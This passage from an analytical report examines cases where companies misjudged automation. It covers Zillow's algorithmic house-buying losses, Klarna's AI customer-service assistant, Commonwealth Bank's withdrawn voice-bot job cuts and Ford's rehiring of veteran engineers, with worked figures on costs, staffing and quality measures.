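The trial is now unlikely to take place, so a court will probably never decide which account is right. On 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). Insurance will cover about $48 million of that, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval when Zillow announced it. The payment equals about 70% of the original write-down, so Zillow's statements about the business may have cost it nearly as much as a quarter's overpriced houses.

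### Opendoor and Offerpad in the same market

Comparing Zillow with its rivals is a better test of whether unpredictable prices fully explain its losses. The rivals were also buying houses on algorithmic forecasts in 2021, so if unpredictable prices were the whole explanation, they should have had similar losses at about the same time.

Zillow's competitors did not lose as heavily. Opendoor bought about 15,000 houses in the third quarter of 2021, over 50% more than Zillow, and the whole company lost $57 million. Offerpad, which was much smaller, made a small profit for the year. Both firms kept buying after Zillow stopped. Zillow lost heavily on houses even though national prices were still rising that autumn, although more slowly than in the spring.

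This comparison suggests that the cause was specific to Zillow, but it doesn't show that the overlays were responsible. Opendoor had been in the business four years longer and may have had better models or a more reliable supply of contractors. Even the investors' account begins with a forecast that was too low in early 2021, and a better forecast would have removed much of the reason for Project Ketchup.

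Events in 2022 gave Barton's argument more support. Mortgage rates more than doubled, and house prices fell in many cities. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion that year and Offerpad about $150 million. Redfin, another property website, closed its house-buying business in November. If Zillow had reached 5,000 purchases a month by then, it could have been holding tens of thousands of houses when prices began to fall. Unpredictable prices were therefore a good reason to leave the business, but they are a weak explanation for Zillow's losses in 2021.

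### A cap on purchases and a check on overrides

If Barton's account is right, Zillow needed a limit on how many houses it could buy before resales confirmed its forecast. In the spring of 2021, its results missed the target by about 6%, or $24,000 on a $400,000 house. If Zillow had been willing to lose $100 million on a bad forecast, dividing that by $24,000 gives a cap of about 4,200 houses, including those under contract. The cap would have risen only as the forecasts became more accurate, reaching 12,500 houses at an error of 2%.

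The cap has to be based on forecast errors in both directions. A cap based only on losses would have let Zillow expand throughout the spring, when its forecasts were wrong in its favour. At the roughly $31,000 per house that Zillow later wrote off, a cap of 4,200 houses would have limited the loss to about $130 million, compared with the $544 million to $569 million Zillow expected to lose.

Resale results arrive late, so the cap would work better if it also used earlier signals. KeyBanc compared Zillow's asking prices with what Zillow had paid, without waiting for the houses to sell. Zillow could have made the same comparison if, as it later argued in court, KeyBanc's report contained only public information.

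Zillow did expand somewhat in stages, growing from two markets to 22 in under two years. It could learn from this whether it could run the business in a new city, but not how the business would do when prices slowed across the country, because prices were rising during nearly all of the expansion. Staying small, with the option to expand later, was most valuable while that was unknown. Zillow's managers would have objected, correctly in the short run, that staying small meant losing customers to Opendoor.

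If the investors are right, Zillow also needed any override of the model to be approved by someone independent, who had no purchase target to meet and could refuse. US bank regulators have long asked banks for a similar check in their guidance on model risk. The approver could have demanded a reason, a maximum size and an expiry date for each overlay. Zillow allowed itself a 2% error, so a 7% overlay should have been hard to approve. Zillow could also have left the overlay off a random tenth of its offers to measure how many extra houses it was buying and how much more it was paying for them.

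If senior managers wanted the overlays, as the investors allege, an approver who reported to those managers would probably have agreed. A purchase cap is more reliable because it limits the loss whether the error comes from the model or the people overriding it. It could also include a limit on unrenovated houses, so that purchases slowed automatically when contractors fell behind.

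## Klarna, 2024 to 2026: an AI assistant in customer service

Klarna lets shoppers pay for purchases later or in instalments. Early in 2024 it gave most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. It is mostly untrue, though widely believed, that Klarna dismissed 700 employees, found that the AI could not do their work, and had to hire people again.

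The case does show how late a loss of quality can appear. Zillow eventually learned from resale prices how wrong its forecasts had been. Customer service chats have no comparable measure, so a firm can see its savings on them long before it can see the losses.

### The first month

Klarna published its first results in late February 2024, a month after the assistant went live worldwide. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

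Klarna also said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. This figure is a workload converted to headcount, so it depends on how much work one agent can do. Split among 700 people, 2.3 million conversations a month is about 3,300 each, or more than 150 per working day. At 11 minutes each, handled one at a time, a day's chats would take one agent more than 27 hours. Either human agents handled several chats at once, the 11 minutes included waiting, or many of the assistant's conversations would have taken a person very little time.

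### What the quality figures left out

Klarna published two measures of quality. Customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The second is more informative because a customer whose problem persists usually has to come back. But some customers give up instead, and others may phone, so fewer repeat inquiries don't always mean more problems were solved.

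The satisfaction comparison is weaker because the assistant and the human agents probably handled different questions. For example, a firm's human agents might satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones. If 250 of 300 chats are easy and 50 are hard, the agents satisfy 85% of customers overall. The firm then gives 200 of the easy chats to an assistant that satisfies 75% of customers. The human agents keep 50 easy chats and 50 hard ones, so their average also drops to 75%. The firm can truthfully report that the assistant is on par with its human agents, although the assistant is 15 percentage points worse on easy questions and overall satisfaction has fallen from 85% to 75%.

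The mix of questions Klarna's customers asked isn't public, but an outside test suggests that the assistant did best with simple ones. Gergely Orosz, an engineer who writes about technology, found that it recited Klarna's documentation accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. He called it "underwhelming" and compared it to a filter in front of customer support, though he praised it for not making things up. This was one user's experience, but it is a reason to ask how many of the 2.3 million conversations a human agent had to finish.

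### The hiring freeze

Klarna stopped hiring for all roles except engineering before the assistant went live, and it did not replace other employees who left. Siemiatkowski said the freeze began in September 2023, according to Verdict, while eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* dates it to December.

Klarna had about 3,800 active positions in August 2024, down from about 5,000 a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024). None of these reductions came from redundancies, as The Independent's *Buy now, pay later company plans to nearly halve workforce* reported. Siemiatkowski said that headcount could eventually fall to 2,000.

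In December, Fortune (2024) reported that he had also promised the remaining employees faster pay rises, funded by part of the savings from AI. The promise helped win their support, but it may also have given them less reason to point out where AI was doing the work badly.

The AI assistant cannot account for all of the savings. Banking Dive's headcounts below and Fintech Takes' cost figures both come from the prospectus for Klarna's share sale.

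| Year | Employees at year end | Customer service and operations costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | $287 million |
| 2023 | 4,352 | $240 million |
| 2024 | 3,422 | $203 million |

Klarna lost 1,175 employees in 2023, before the assistant launched, and 930 in 2024. Its costs fell by $47 million in 2023 and by $37 million in 2024. The 2024 saving is close to the $40 million that Klarna expected from the assistant, but costs had fallen by more the year before without it. However, Klarna's revenue rose 27% in the first half of 2024, and serving more customers without the assistant might have pushed costs up.

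Attrition is a fairly cautious way to shrink, because the firm pays no severance and can start hiring again whenever it likes. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, by contrast, announced job cuts when it introduced a voice bot in 2025 and had to withdraw them within weeks. But with attrition, the firm doesn't choose who leaves. People with good offers elsewhere tend to go first, and they may be the ones the firm would most want back.

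### What changed in May 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said that Klarna would invest in human support and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Fortune reported the interview in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025).

Klarna began with a pilot of two freelance agents, who could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Siemiatkowski compared the arrangement to Uber and hoped to recruit some of Klarna's customers. According to eMarketer, Klarna planned to replace the "few thousand human agents" it used through outsourcing.

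That plan makes his admission harder to interpret, because Siemiatkowski was talking about how Klarna had organised customer service and may have meant the outsourced human agents as well as the assistant. If so, cheap outsourcing was at least part of the reason quality fell. Ivanova gives no measure of the decline and no start date.

Klarna denied that it was retreating. A spokesperson told Fortune that it was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing employees who left, with freelance customer service agents as the exception. In City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*, the company described the two agents as an "addition, not a rehire or reversal" and pointed out that it had never fully removed human support. Klarna was preparing to go public, so it had an interest in presenting its AI as a success. But its description of the pilot is fair, because two agents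 are very few compared with the 700 whose work the assistant supposedly did.

### Correcting the popular version

The number 700 probably causes confusion because it appears twice in Klarna's history. Klarna laid off 700 employees in 2022, and TechRadar had already warned in the headline of *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* that the two figures were unconnected. The mistake still appeared in August 2026, in the headline of a Polish article, *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees") (Chum, 2026).

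Most of the agents whose work the assistant took over were probably not Klarna employees. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* says that the company outsources its customer service operations. The fall in headcount and the work of the assistant are therefore largely separate matters, although Klarna often mentioned them together. Klarna's statement about redundancies covers only its own staff. If outside firms received fewer chats from Klarna, some of their agents may have lost work.

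Klarna also kept the assistant. On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). The period covered by the $60 million is unclear. If it is the total since launch, it comes to roughly $35 million a year, somewhat less than the $40 million Klarna had expected for 2024. If it is an annual figure, the assistant has done considerably better than Klarna expected.

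The workforce also kept shrinking after the supposed return to human staff. Klarna had 2,795 employees at the end of 2025, 18% fewer than a year earlier. During the year 740 people left, which implies it hired about 110 to 170. Klarna (2026) reported that its workforce had shrunk by 49% since 2022, while revenue had grown by 104%.

The evidence on customer satisfaction is older and more limited. The latest comparison with human agents appears to be in Siemiatkowski's August 2024 letter to shareholders, which Finextra quotes. He wrote that the assistant was "maintaining the same customer satisfaction scores as human agents". Nine months later he spoke of lower quality. Both statements could be true if the assistant handled easier questions, if quality fell in the meantime, or if the human agents had also become worse.

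Klarna is still adding AI products. In November 2026 it announced a separate assistant that shops, makes bookings and handles returns through WhatsApp and iMessage. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reported that only a small first group of users had access. The customer service assistant, by contrast, handled two-thirds of chats in its first month.

### What Klarna reversed, and what it cost

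Klarna reversed one part of its hiring policy and, if it kept Siemiatkowski's promise, the priority it gave to cost. This counts here as at most a partial reversal, because the assistant stayed in place and took on more work.

The pilot cost very little. If the 400 kronor is an hourly rate, two agents working full time would cost about $150,000 a year, or 0.25% of the $60 million saving. Klarna may have spent more on other staff. Shortly before the share sale in September 2025, it was telling some engineers and marketers that their roles were no longer needed and moving them into customer support, according to three unnamed employees quoted in Briefly's *Klarna is reassigning engineers and marketers to customer support*. Klarna may have been short of human agents, or it may have found customer support a convenient place for employees it no longer needed elsewhere, but engineers are expensive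 to use as support agents in either case.

Klarna could change course easily because it had kept human agents available. They still handled a third of the chats when the assistant launched, and the assistant could transfer customers to them. To move work back, Klarna mainly had to send more chats to people and make sure its suppliers had enough agents. It had no commitment comparable to Zillow's, which had to finish buying thousands of houses after it decided to stop.

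Any larger harm would have fallen on customers who got poor answers, and on Klarna if they took their business elsewhere. The company's results don't separate any such lost business from everything else that affects sales. Revenue was $1.01 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026), and shows no obvious damage from customer service.

### Why quality falls later than cost

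A firm records its own costs, so it can see the savings from an AI assistant quickly. If the assistant takes over two-thirds of the chats, the next invoices from the outsourcing firms can already be lower. The firm may learn of a wrong answer later, because the customer first has to be affected by it, notice it, connect it with the chat and do something about it.

Klarna's products add to this delay because its loans last about 40 days on average. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that Klarna has registered a return, the customer may not find out until the payment is due. Many of the assistant's first-month mistakes would therefore have been invisible when Klarna published its results.

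Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer in 2% more of its conversations than a person would. At the first month's volume, that is 46,000 extra wrong answers a month. Customers discover them after 40 days, and their complaints reach managers in a monthly report up to 30 days later. In those 70 days, the assistant gives about 107,000 extra wrong answers, and Klarna saves almost $8 million if the savings arrive at the expected rate of $40 million a year.

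The same numbers help explain how cost can dominate a decision even when managers know about the errors. Klarna saves about $72 for each extra wrong answer. An average customer brings in about $30 a year in revenue, so even if every wrong answer drove a customer away, it would take almost two and a half years for the lost revenue to cancel the saving. Customers who also use Klarna's card, savings accounts or longer loans bring in $107 a year each, so losing one of them cancels the saving in about eight months. Poor service therefore costs Klarna more as it becomes a bank, which may be one reason for the change of emphasis in 2025.

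### Measures that would have shown it sooner

Repeat contacts are the fastest of the useful measures, because many customers with an unsolved problem come back within days. Klarna was right to publish a figure for them. The count is reliable only if it follows each customer across chat, phone and callbacks. Otherwise, a customer who gives up on the assistant and phones instead is counted as a success. Counting how often customers ask for a person also helps, since they do so during the chat itself.

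Complaints take longer but show which mistakes matter. Klarna's annual report describes a fairly thorough system in which staff classify each complaint by cause and compile monthly trend reports. If staff also record whether the assistant or a person handled the customer's first contact, managers could learn of a rise in complaints about the assistant within about two months. Klarna admitted the problem in May 2025, 15 months after the first results, although its managers may have known about it for much of that time.

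Klarna also asks customers after a phone call or chat whether their problem was resolved and how satisfied they were. These surveys can detect rude or useless answers, but they are poor at detecting confident wrong ones, because a customer who has just received one thinks the problem is solved.

Customer loss is the most important measure and the slowest to appear, and a company's customer total can easily hide it. Klarna's active customers grew by 28% in 2025, or about 26 million, to 118 million. They reached 122 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026). Growth has slowed a lot, but these totals don't show whether customer service contributed, and new customers can replace those who leave in frustration. A better test would compare customers who used the assistant with customers who had the same kind of problem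 and spoke to a person. To make that comparison fair, Klarna would have to keep sending a random share of its ordinary chats to people.

Someone has to decide in advance which results on these measures would be bad enough to stop the automation. According to its annual report, Klarna has not yet set time-bound, outcome-oriented targets for its impacts on consumers. A simple stop threshold could apply to one type of question at a time. For example, Klarna could send refund questions back to people if, for two weeks in a row, customers who ask the assistant about refunds come back 2 percentage points more often than those who ask a person. People would then handle those questions until Klarna found the cause.

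## Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2025: job cuts withdrawn within weeks

In late July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to handle calls. On 21 August it apologised and said it still needed the jobs. Because it corrected the mistake in about four weeks, while the 45 people were still on its payroll, it avoided most of the cost. Klarna took more than a year to say publicly that its quality had suffered.

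### From the voice bot to the apology

The bank put an AI bot on its customer enquiries line in June 2025, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*. The bot triaged incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

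The 45 jobs were half of the 90 that the bank planned to cut. Some of the other 45 belonged to staff who answered customers through online chat. In HRD's *CBA makes workforce changes amid AI rollout*, a spokesperson said that automating simple queries let staff concentrate on complex ones. The bank was consulting the affected employees and looking for other work for them, and its retail bank had about 450 vacancies.

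Staff told the union that calls were rising. Managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union asked the bank for evidence and complained in *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* that it had received none for the figure of 2,000. It also said the bank would not hand over its health and safety risk assessment or explain how it had chosen the 45 roles. In August the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

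The bank withdrew the cuts four days before the next hearing. It let the 45 employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another role in the bank and leaving with a payment.

### What the bank admitted

The bank admitted less than some reports suggest. In a statement quoted by Information Age, it said that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. It said it should have been more thorough and was reviewing its internal processes. It did not mention call volumes in the statement or say whether the bot worked.

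The union gives a more specific account in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, reporting that management admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. This is the union's report of what the bank said, but it is believable because it is much milder than the union's own accusation that the bank's claim was "an outright lie", as its members had called it. Campbell (2025), in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*, writes that the bank reportedly had to admit that calls had not fallen by 2,000 a week. Neither the bank's statement nor the admission reported by the union includes this.

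The bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week, the bot removed 2,000, and customers made 3,000 extra calls for an unrelated reason. Staff would then answer 51,000 calls, more than before, even though the bot was doing what the bank claimed. In that case, the job cuts depended on the false assumption that other calls would stay level, and no test of the bot could have revealed the error.

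This may also explain why the bank's existing AI governance did not prevent the mistake. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) lists a model risk framework released in 2021 or 2022, an AI policy it began implementing in 2023, and a dedicated governance forum set up in 2024. Such controls usually cover how an AI system behaves, so they can easily miss a forecast of how many people a call centre will need in October, even when a new AI system is the reason for the forecast.

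### How many jobs 2,000 calls could replace

The bank has not published its staffing model, so it is unclear how it got from 2,000 calls a week to 45 jobs. A rough calculation suggests that the calls alone could not justify the cut. If each call takes 8 minutes of an employee's time, 2,000 calls take about 267 hours. If each employee spends 30 hours a week on calls, the bot would replace roughly nine people. To occupy 45 people, the calls would have to last about 40 minutes each.

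The answer changes with the assumptions, but it stays well below 45 within a plausible range:

| Time per call | Staff replaced, at 30 hours of calls each | Staff replaced, at 20 hours of calls each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 8 |
| 8 minutes | 9 | 13 |
| 15 minutes | 17 | 25 |

The simple calls a bot can take over are probably shorter than average, so the top row is more likely than the bottom one.

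The bot could also have saved time by shortening the calls that still reached staff. The bank had about 2,400 contact centre employees. If each spent 30 hours a week on 8-minute calls, together they would answer 540,000 calls a week, and saving about seven seconds per call would free the other 36 people. A bot that finds out what callers want before an employee picks up could plausibly save that much. The bank may also have had reasons unrelated to the bot for cutting some of the jobs.

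However, a rise of about 2% in calls from any cause would have cancelled the whole saving. On the same assumptions, 45 people answer about 10,000 calls a week, just under 2% of the estimated total of 540,000. The true total was probably lower, because not everyone in a contact centre answers calls all week. The cut would then have been a larger share of the total, and it would have taken a somewhat bigger rise to cancel the saving. The bank had at most two months of results when it announced the cuts, and those months included the end of the Australian tax year on 30 June, so it would have been hard to separate the effect of the bot from ordinary changes in demand.

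To justify the 45 job cuts, the bot needed to save about 1,350 staff hours a week, after accounting for any change in the length of the remaining calls. The bank could measure the savings by letting a random sample of callers bypass the bot and comparing how much staff time the two groups used. Even if the bot did save 1,350 hours, the cuts would have been safe only if demand was not rising at the same time.

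### What the law required

Australian law requires an enterprise agreement, the collective contract between an employer and its staff, to include a term on consultation. The Fair Work Commission publishes a model term, which applies once an employer has made a "definite decision" to introduce a major change, including a change of technology, that is likely to have a significant effect on employees. The employer must notify the employees concerned, who can appoint a union to represent them. It must also discuss the effects with them, give them the relevant information in writing and genuinely consider what they say. It may withhold commercially sensitive information, so an employer could dispute whether it must share call data.

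The Commission approved the bank's own agreement in October 2023, according to FairWork Mate's *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2023*, so the model term is only a guide to what the bank had to do. When staff voted on the agreement, the union told them in *Vote Yes for your new EA at CBA* that it improved their rights to consultation and redeployment.

The word "redundant" in the bank's apology also has legal consequences. An employer can defend a dismissal as a genuine redundancy only if it no longer needs anyone to do the job, has consulted as its agreement requires and could not reasonably have moved the person to other work. Once the bank accepted that it still needed the 45 jobs, it could not have relied on that defence.

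If employers have to consult workers only after a definite decision, consultation starts rather late, because managers have already committed themselves to a plan. The Fair Work Commission (2024) considered this problem and recorded some parties' objection that a duty to consult whenever an employer "proposed" a major change would be too uncertain. The model term still refers to a definite decision (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The objection is reasonable, since firms consider many changes that they never make. But if the case for a cut depends on a workload forecast, the people doing the work can help most before anyone has acted on the forecast.

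### What the tribunal did and did not decide

The bank withdrew the 45 cuts before the Commission ruled on them. The Commission therefore made no finding on whether the bot had reduced calls, or on whether the bank had broken its duty to consult.

This dispute is easy to confuse with another between the same parties, over 283 job cuts, mostly in technology. The union suspected that the bank was moving those jobs to India. The Commission ordered the bank to answer the union's questions, according to the union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*. The bank then reviewed the cuts and found that jobs in India were replacing two of the roles. It also withdrew 30 advertisements for jobs there, as the union reported in *We've held CBA to account*.

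Accounts differ on how that dispute ended. *'These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny'* (Robbie, 2025) describes a judgment that the bank had not been fully transparent. In its own summary, the union says only that the Commission "suggested" a joint review of the process. The bank replied that the two roles belonged to teams already mostly in India, and that the matter was resolved.

The technology dispute shows how an outside body can help even without ruling on the job cuts themselves, because a firm that has to answer detailed questions may find its own mistakes. The same pressure may have worked in the voice bot case. The timing of the apology suggests it did, but the bank may simply have reversed the cuts because it saw call volumes rising.

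### Worker consultation as a check on automation

Employees were well placed to notice this error because they answered the calls. The bank could easily verify their evidence by checking its own records of overtime and calls taken by team leaders. Consultation then gave employees a way to reach people with the authority to stop the cuts. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had no duty to act on the warnings they received.

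Employees have a strong interest in opposing job cuts, even justified ones, so an objection alone is weak evidence that a forecast is wrong. Objections are most useful when they make the firm produce its data. Consultation is also limited to changes that affect employees, so it would not have helped Zillow discover that it was paying too much for houses.

The bank could have caught the error without the union's intervention by setting a test that had to be met before any cuts. For example, it could have declared no role redundant until the number of calls reaching staff had stayed below its old level for three months, with no increase in overtime. If the union's account of overtime is right, the July plan would have failed this test immediately.

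### What the reversal cost

The reversal was cheap mainly because the 45 employees had not left. The bank had to keep paying wages it had hoped to save, but it did not have to recruit or train anyone. If all 45 had left and each replacement had cost A$30,000, the bank would have spent A$1.35 million. It would also have lacked the staff time to answer about 10,000 calls a week until the replacements were ready.

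The bank could also abandon the cut without disrupting much else, because it affected less than 2% of contact centre staff. Managers who have promised investors the savings from several thousand redundancies would find it much harder to admit an error after four weeks.

Most of the harm fell on the employees. The union said some had worked at the bank for decades and suddenly faced being unable to pay their bills. Any who took the exit payment left a job the bank still needed done, so the bank would have paid to lose their experience. The apology was also badly timed for the bank's head, Matt Comyn, who was the only chief executive at the government's productivity roundtable that week.

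### AI and staffing since the reversal

The bank has continued to expand its use of AI. In 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI that included giving staff ChatGPT Enterprise. In July 2026 it was preparing to extend an AI agent that connects customers to the right support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

In February 2026 the bank announced a programme of about A$90 million over three years to retrain staff and help them change jobs. Commonwealth Bank's *Future workforce* (2026) says about 5,000 employees had started new roles inside the bank in the previous year. Comyn said the bank had worked constructively with unions on the programme (Commonwealth Bank, 2026). At about the same time, the bank cut roughly 300 jobs, most of them in technology, according to the union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*.

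The bank later announced more cuts. Henderson (2026), in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push*, reported that automation directly affected six positions in the next round. *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (Information Age, 2026) reported another 172 technology redundancies in September, bringing the year's total to more than 1,000 by the union's count. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected that year had moved to other roles. It is hard to tell how many of these cuts were due to AI, because the bank attributed them more broadly to changes in customer needs, technology and ways of working.

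The cuts have also attracted attention in parliament, where a committee was due to question the heads of the four largest banks in November 2026. Its chair, Ed Husic, wondered whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopted AI without thinking through the consequences (The Queenslander, *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026).

That month, the bank's employees were also due to vote on a new workplace agreement. According to the union's *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2026* (2026), the proposal would create an AI committee and add a provision on workforce change and retraining. The union had also demanded consultation before any definite decision and the right to have the Commission settle any dispute under the agreement, but its summary of the proposed terms mentions neither. If the final agreement doesn't require consultation before a decision,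 employees might still learn of a mistaken forecast only after the bank has decided to act on it, unless the new committee hears of the bank's plans earlier.

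## Ford, to 2026: automated quality checks and the loss of experienced engineers

Ford, the American car maker, recognised the value of its most experienced engineers only after many of them had left, whereas Commonwealth Bank withdrew its job cuts while the 45 employees were still on its payroll. In June 2026 Ford's executives said that the company had relied too heavily on automated quality systems and had added about 350 veterans, known internally as "gray beards", over three years. The case shows that knowledge nobody wrote down can be expensive to replace, but it is much weaker evidence that AI made Ford's cars worse.

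### What Ford had automated

Ford has not said which tools disappointed it or when it introduced them. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said that the company "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems", according to Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, spoke of automation, machine learning and AI tools together, so it is unclear how much of the system was AI and how much was conventional inspection software.

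The best-documented tools are cameras on the assembly line. One system uses ordinary smartphones and IBM's image recognition software. According to *Ford introduces artificial intelligence for quality control*, one plant fitted about 40 oil pumps a month with defective seals in 2023 and recorded none after the cameras arrived in April 2024. Ford added a live video system called AiTriz in December 2024, MENA TECH reported. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford had more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants by June 2026.

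These cameras are probably not the tools that failed. Ford began adding veterans in about 2023, before either system's start date, and it is still installing cameras. Poon's account of the mistake also fits design software better than cameras. He said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements" would "produce a high-quality product". A camera can check whether a hose is connected without using the car's full design requirements.

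### Why written requirements were not enough

A design requirement usually records a past problem. For example, after a coolant hose fails at 120°C, engineers might require hoses to withstand 140°C. Software can check every new hose against that rule faster and more reliably than a person can. But an engineer who worked on three earlier models may remember that mechanics tend to knock a certain clamp loose when they change the oil filter. Nobody wrote a rule about the clamp, because the engineer just moved it in the next drawing.

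When an engineer removes a fault from a drawing, there is often no record of it, whereas a fault that reaches customers produces warranty claims, repair records and perhaps a new requirement. A tool trained on these records therefore learns least about the faults that engineers were best at preventing. It can seem to work very well while those engineers are still there to catch what it misses.

The damage from losing experienced engineers takes a long time to appear. Cars with a loose clamp pass the automated check and reach customers months or years later, and some customers have to bring them in for repair before anyone notices a pattern. A recent Ford recall shows how long detection can take in this industry. In September 2025 Ford recalled 1.9 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2019 because of faulty rear-view cameras, after 44,123 warranty claims, according to Warranty Week's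 *Mid-Year U.S. Auto Warranty Expenses* (2026). Ford traced that fault to an unauthorised change by a supplier's supplier, so neither AI nor the loss of an experienced engineer is a likely cause.

By the time the claims arrive, the people who would have recognised the fault may have retired. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* reported that many veterans had left Ford before the company could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools.

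Time is a bigger obstacle than salaries to replacing lost experience. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, 350 of them cost $70 million, or about 1.2% of the $5.7 billion that Ford paid for warranty and recall repairs in 2025, so they would pay for themselves by preventing about one repair in 80. But if a model stays in production for six years, a new graduate needs 18 years to see three product cycles, whatever the salary. Ford avoided most of the wait because some former employees were willing to return and its suppliers employed people with similar experience. A firm that discovers its mistake ten years later may be unable to hire from either group.

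### Did Ford replace hundreds of engineers with AI?

Ford's executives said that they had undervalued experience and relied on automated systems. In their published remarks, they did not say that Ford had dismissed engineers and given their work to AI, or explain why the veteran engineers had left. The Tom's Guide headline, *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, therefore goes further than the evidence.

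Not all of the 350 engineers were former employees who came back. Ford told Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", and the article's headline changed after Ford's statement. GoAuto describes them as "brought back, hired or promoted". The engineers Ford promoted had never left, so AI cannot have replaced them. Others came from suppliers. Ford has not published a breakdown, although Ford (2026) says the company hired roughly 300 veterans into vehicle engineering. The other 50 or so may have been promoted or work in other departments.

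It is also unclear whether the AI tools caused any defects. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) collects news reports for a database of AI incidents, and its assessments conflict. According to one, the tools fell short of expectations but caused no harm. According to another, of a Breitbart article, they were a cause of significant quality problems. The more cautious assessment is closer to what Poon said. Ford's quality problems also had other causes. TechSpot mentions difficult launches of the Explorer and Aviator, supply problems during the pandemic, and departments that worked in isolation.

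Ford has kept its AI and is using more of it, but it no longer neglects its experienced staff. The veterans now reprogram the tools, train younger engineers and run mandatory weekly design reviews.

### Warranty and recall costs

In June 2026 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that falling warranty and recall costs were contributing to "literally hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" of benefit. Rosenholtz presents this as money the rehired engineers had saved, but in the fuller quotation that Rogelberg gives, Farley does not say who was responsible for the lower costs.

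Ford's annual report for 2025 gives a less impressive picture. These figures, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, combine ordinary warranty repairs and recalls:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for repairs | $5.83 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Set aside for vehicles sold that year | $6.29 billion | $6.71 billion |
| Added for vehicles sold in earlier years | $2.69 billion | $2.27 billion |
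| Reserve at the end of the year | $14.03 billion | $17.19 billion |

Payments fell by $98 million, or 1.7%. The total Ford set aside for future repairs was just under $9 billion in both years. Farley nevertheless told investors in February 2026 that Ford had lowered its warranty costs, according to MarketBeat (2026). He may have meant a narrower measure. In 2025, for example, Ford treated an estimated $570 million recall for faulty fuel injectors as a "special item", which companies usually leave out of adjusted results.

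Farley's remark fits the first half of 2026 better. According to Warranty Week, Ford set aside about $2.9 billion for repairs to newly sold vehicles, roughly $400 million less than a year earlier, but spent about $3 billion on repairs, around 8% more. The two figures can move in opposite directions because Ford is still repairing older cars while expecting fewer problems with new ones.

That expectation could be wrong. In 2025 Ford had to set aside another $2.27 billion for repairs to vehicles it had already sold, because its earlier estimates were too low. General Motors, its largest American rival, added even more, $3.25 billion, according to Warranty Week (2026), so rising repair costs are not unique to Ford. In *Ford Earnings*, a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, Whiston (2026) thinks Ford is doing a good job on the warranty costs it can control.

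Some news outlets reported that Ford expected $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. That cannot be the total, because Ford paid $1.49 billion in warranty claims in the first quarter alone. The outlets may have misreported Ford's target of saving $1 billion.

Recall counts are even harder to interpret, because a company that searches more thoroughly for faults may issue more recalls for a while and still spend less on them. Ford issued 153 recalls in 2025, more than any other car maker, and 67 in 2026 by early September. One of the 2026 recalls covered 4.4 million vehicles, but Ford found the software fault after only 405 warranty claims and could fix it remotely.

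### How much credit the engineers deserve

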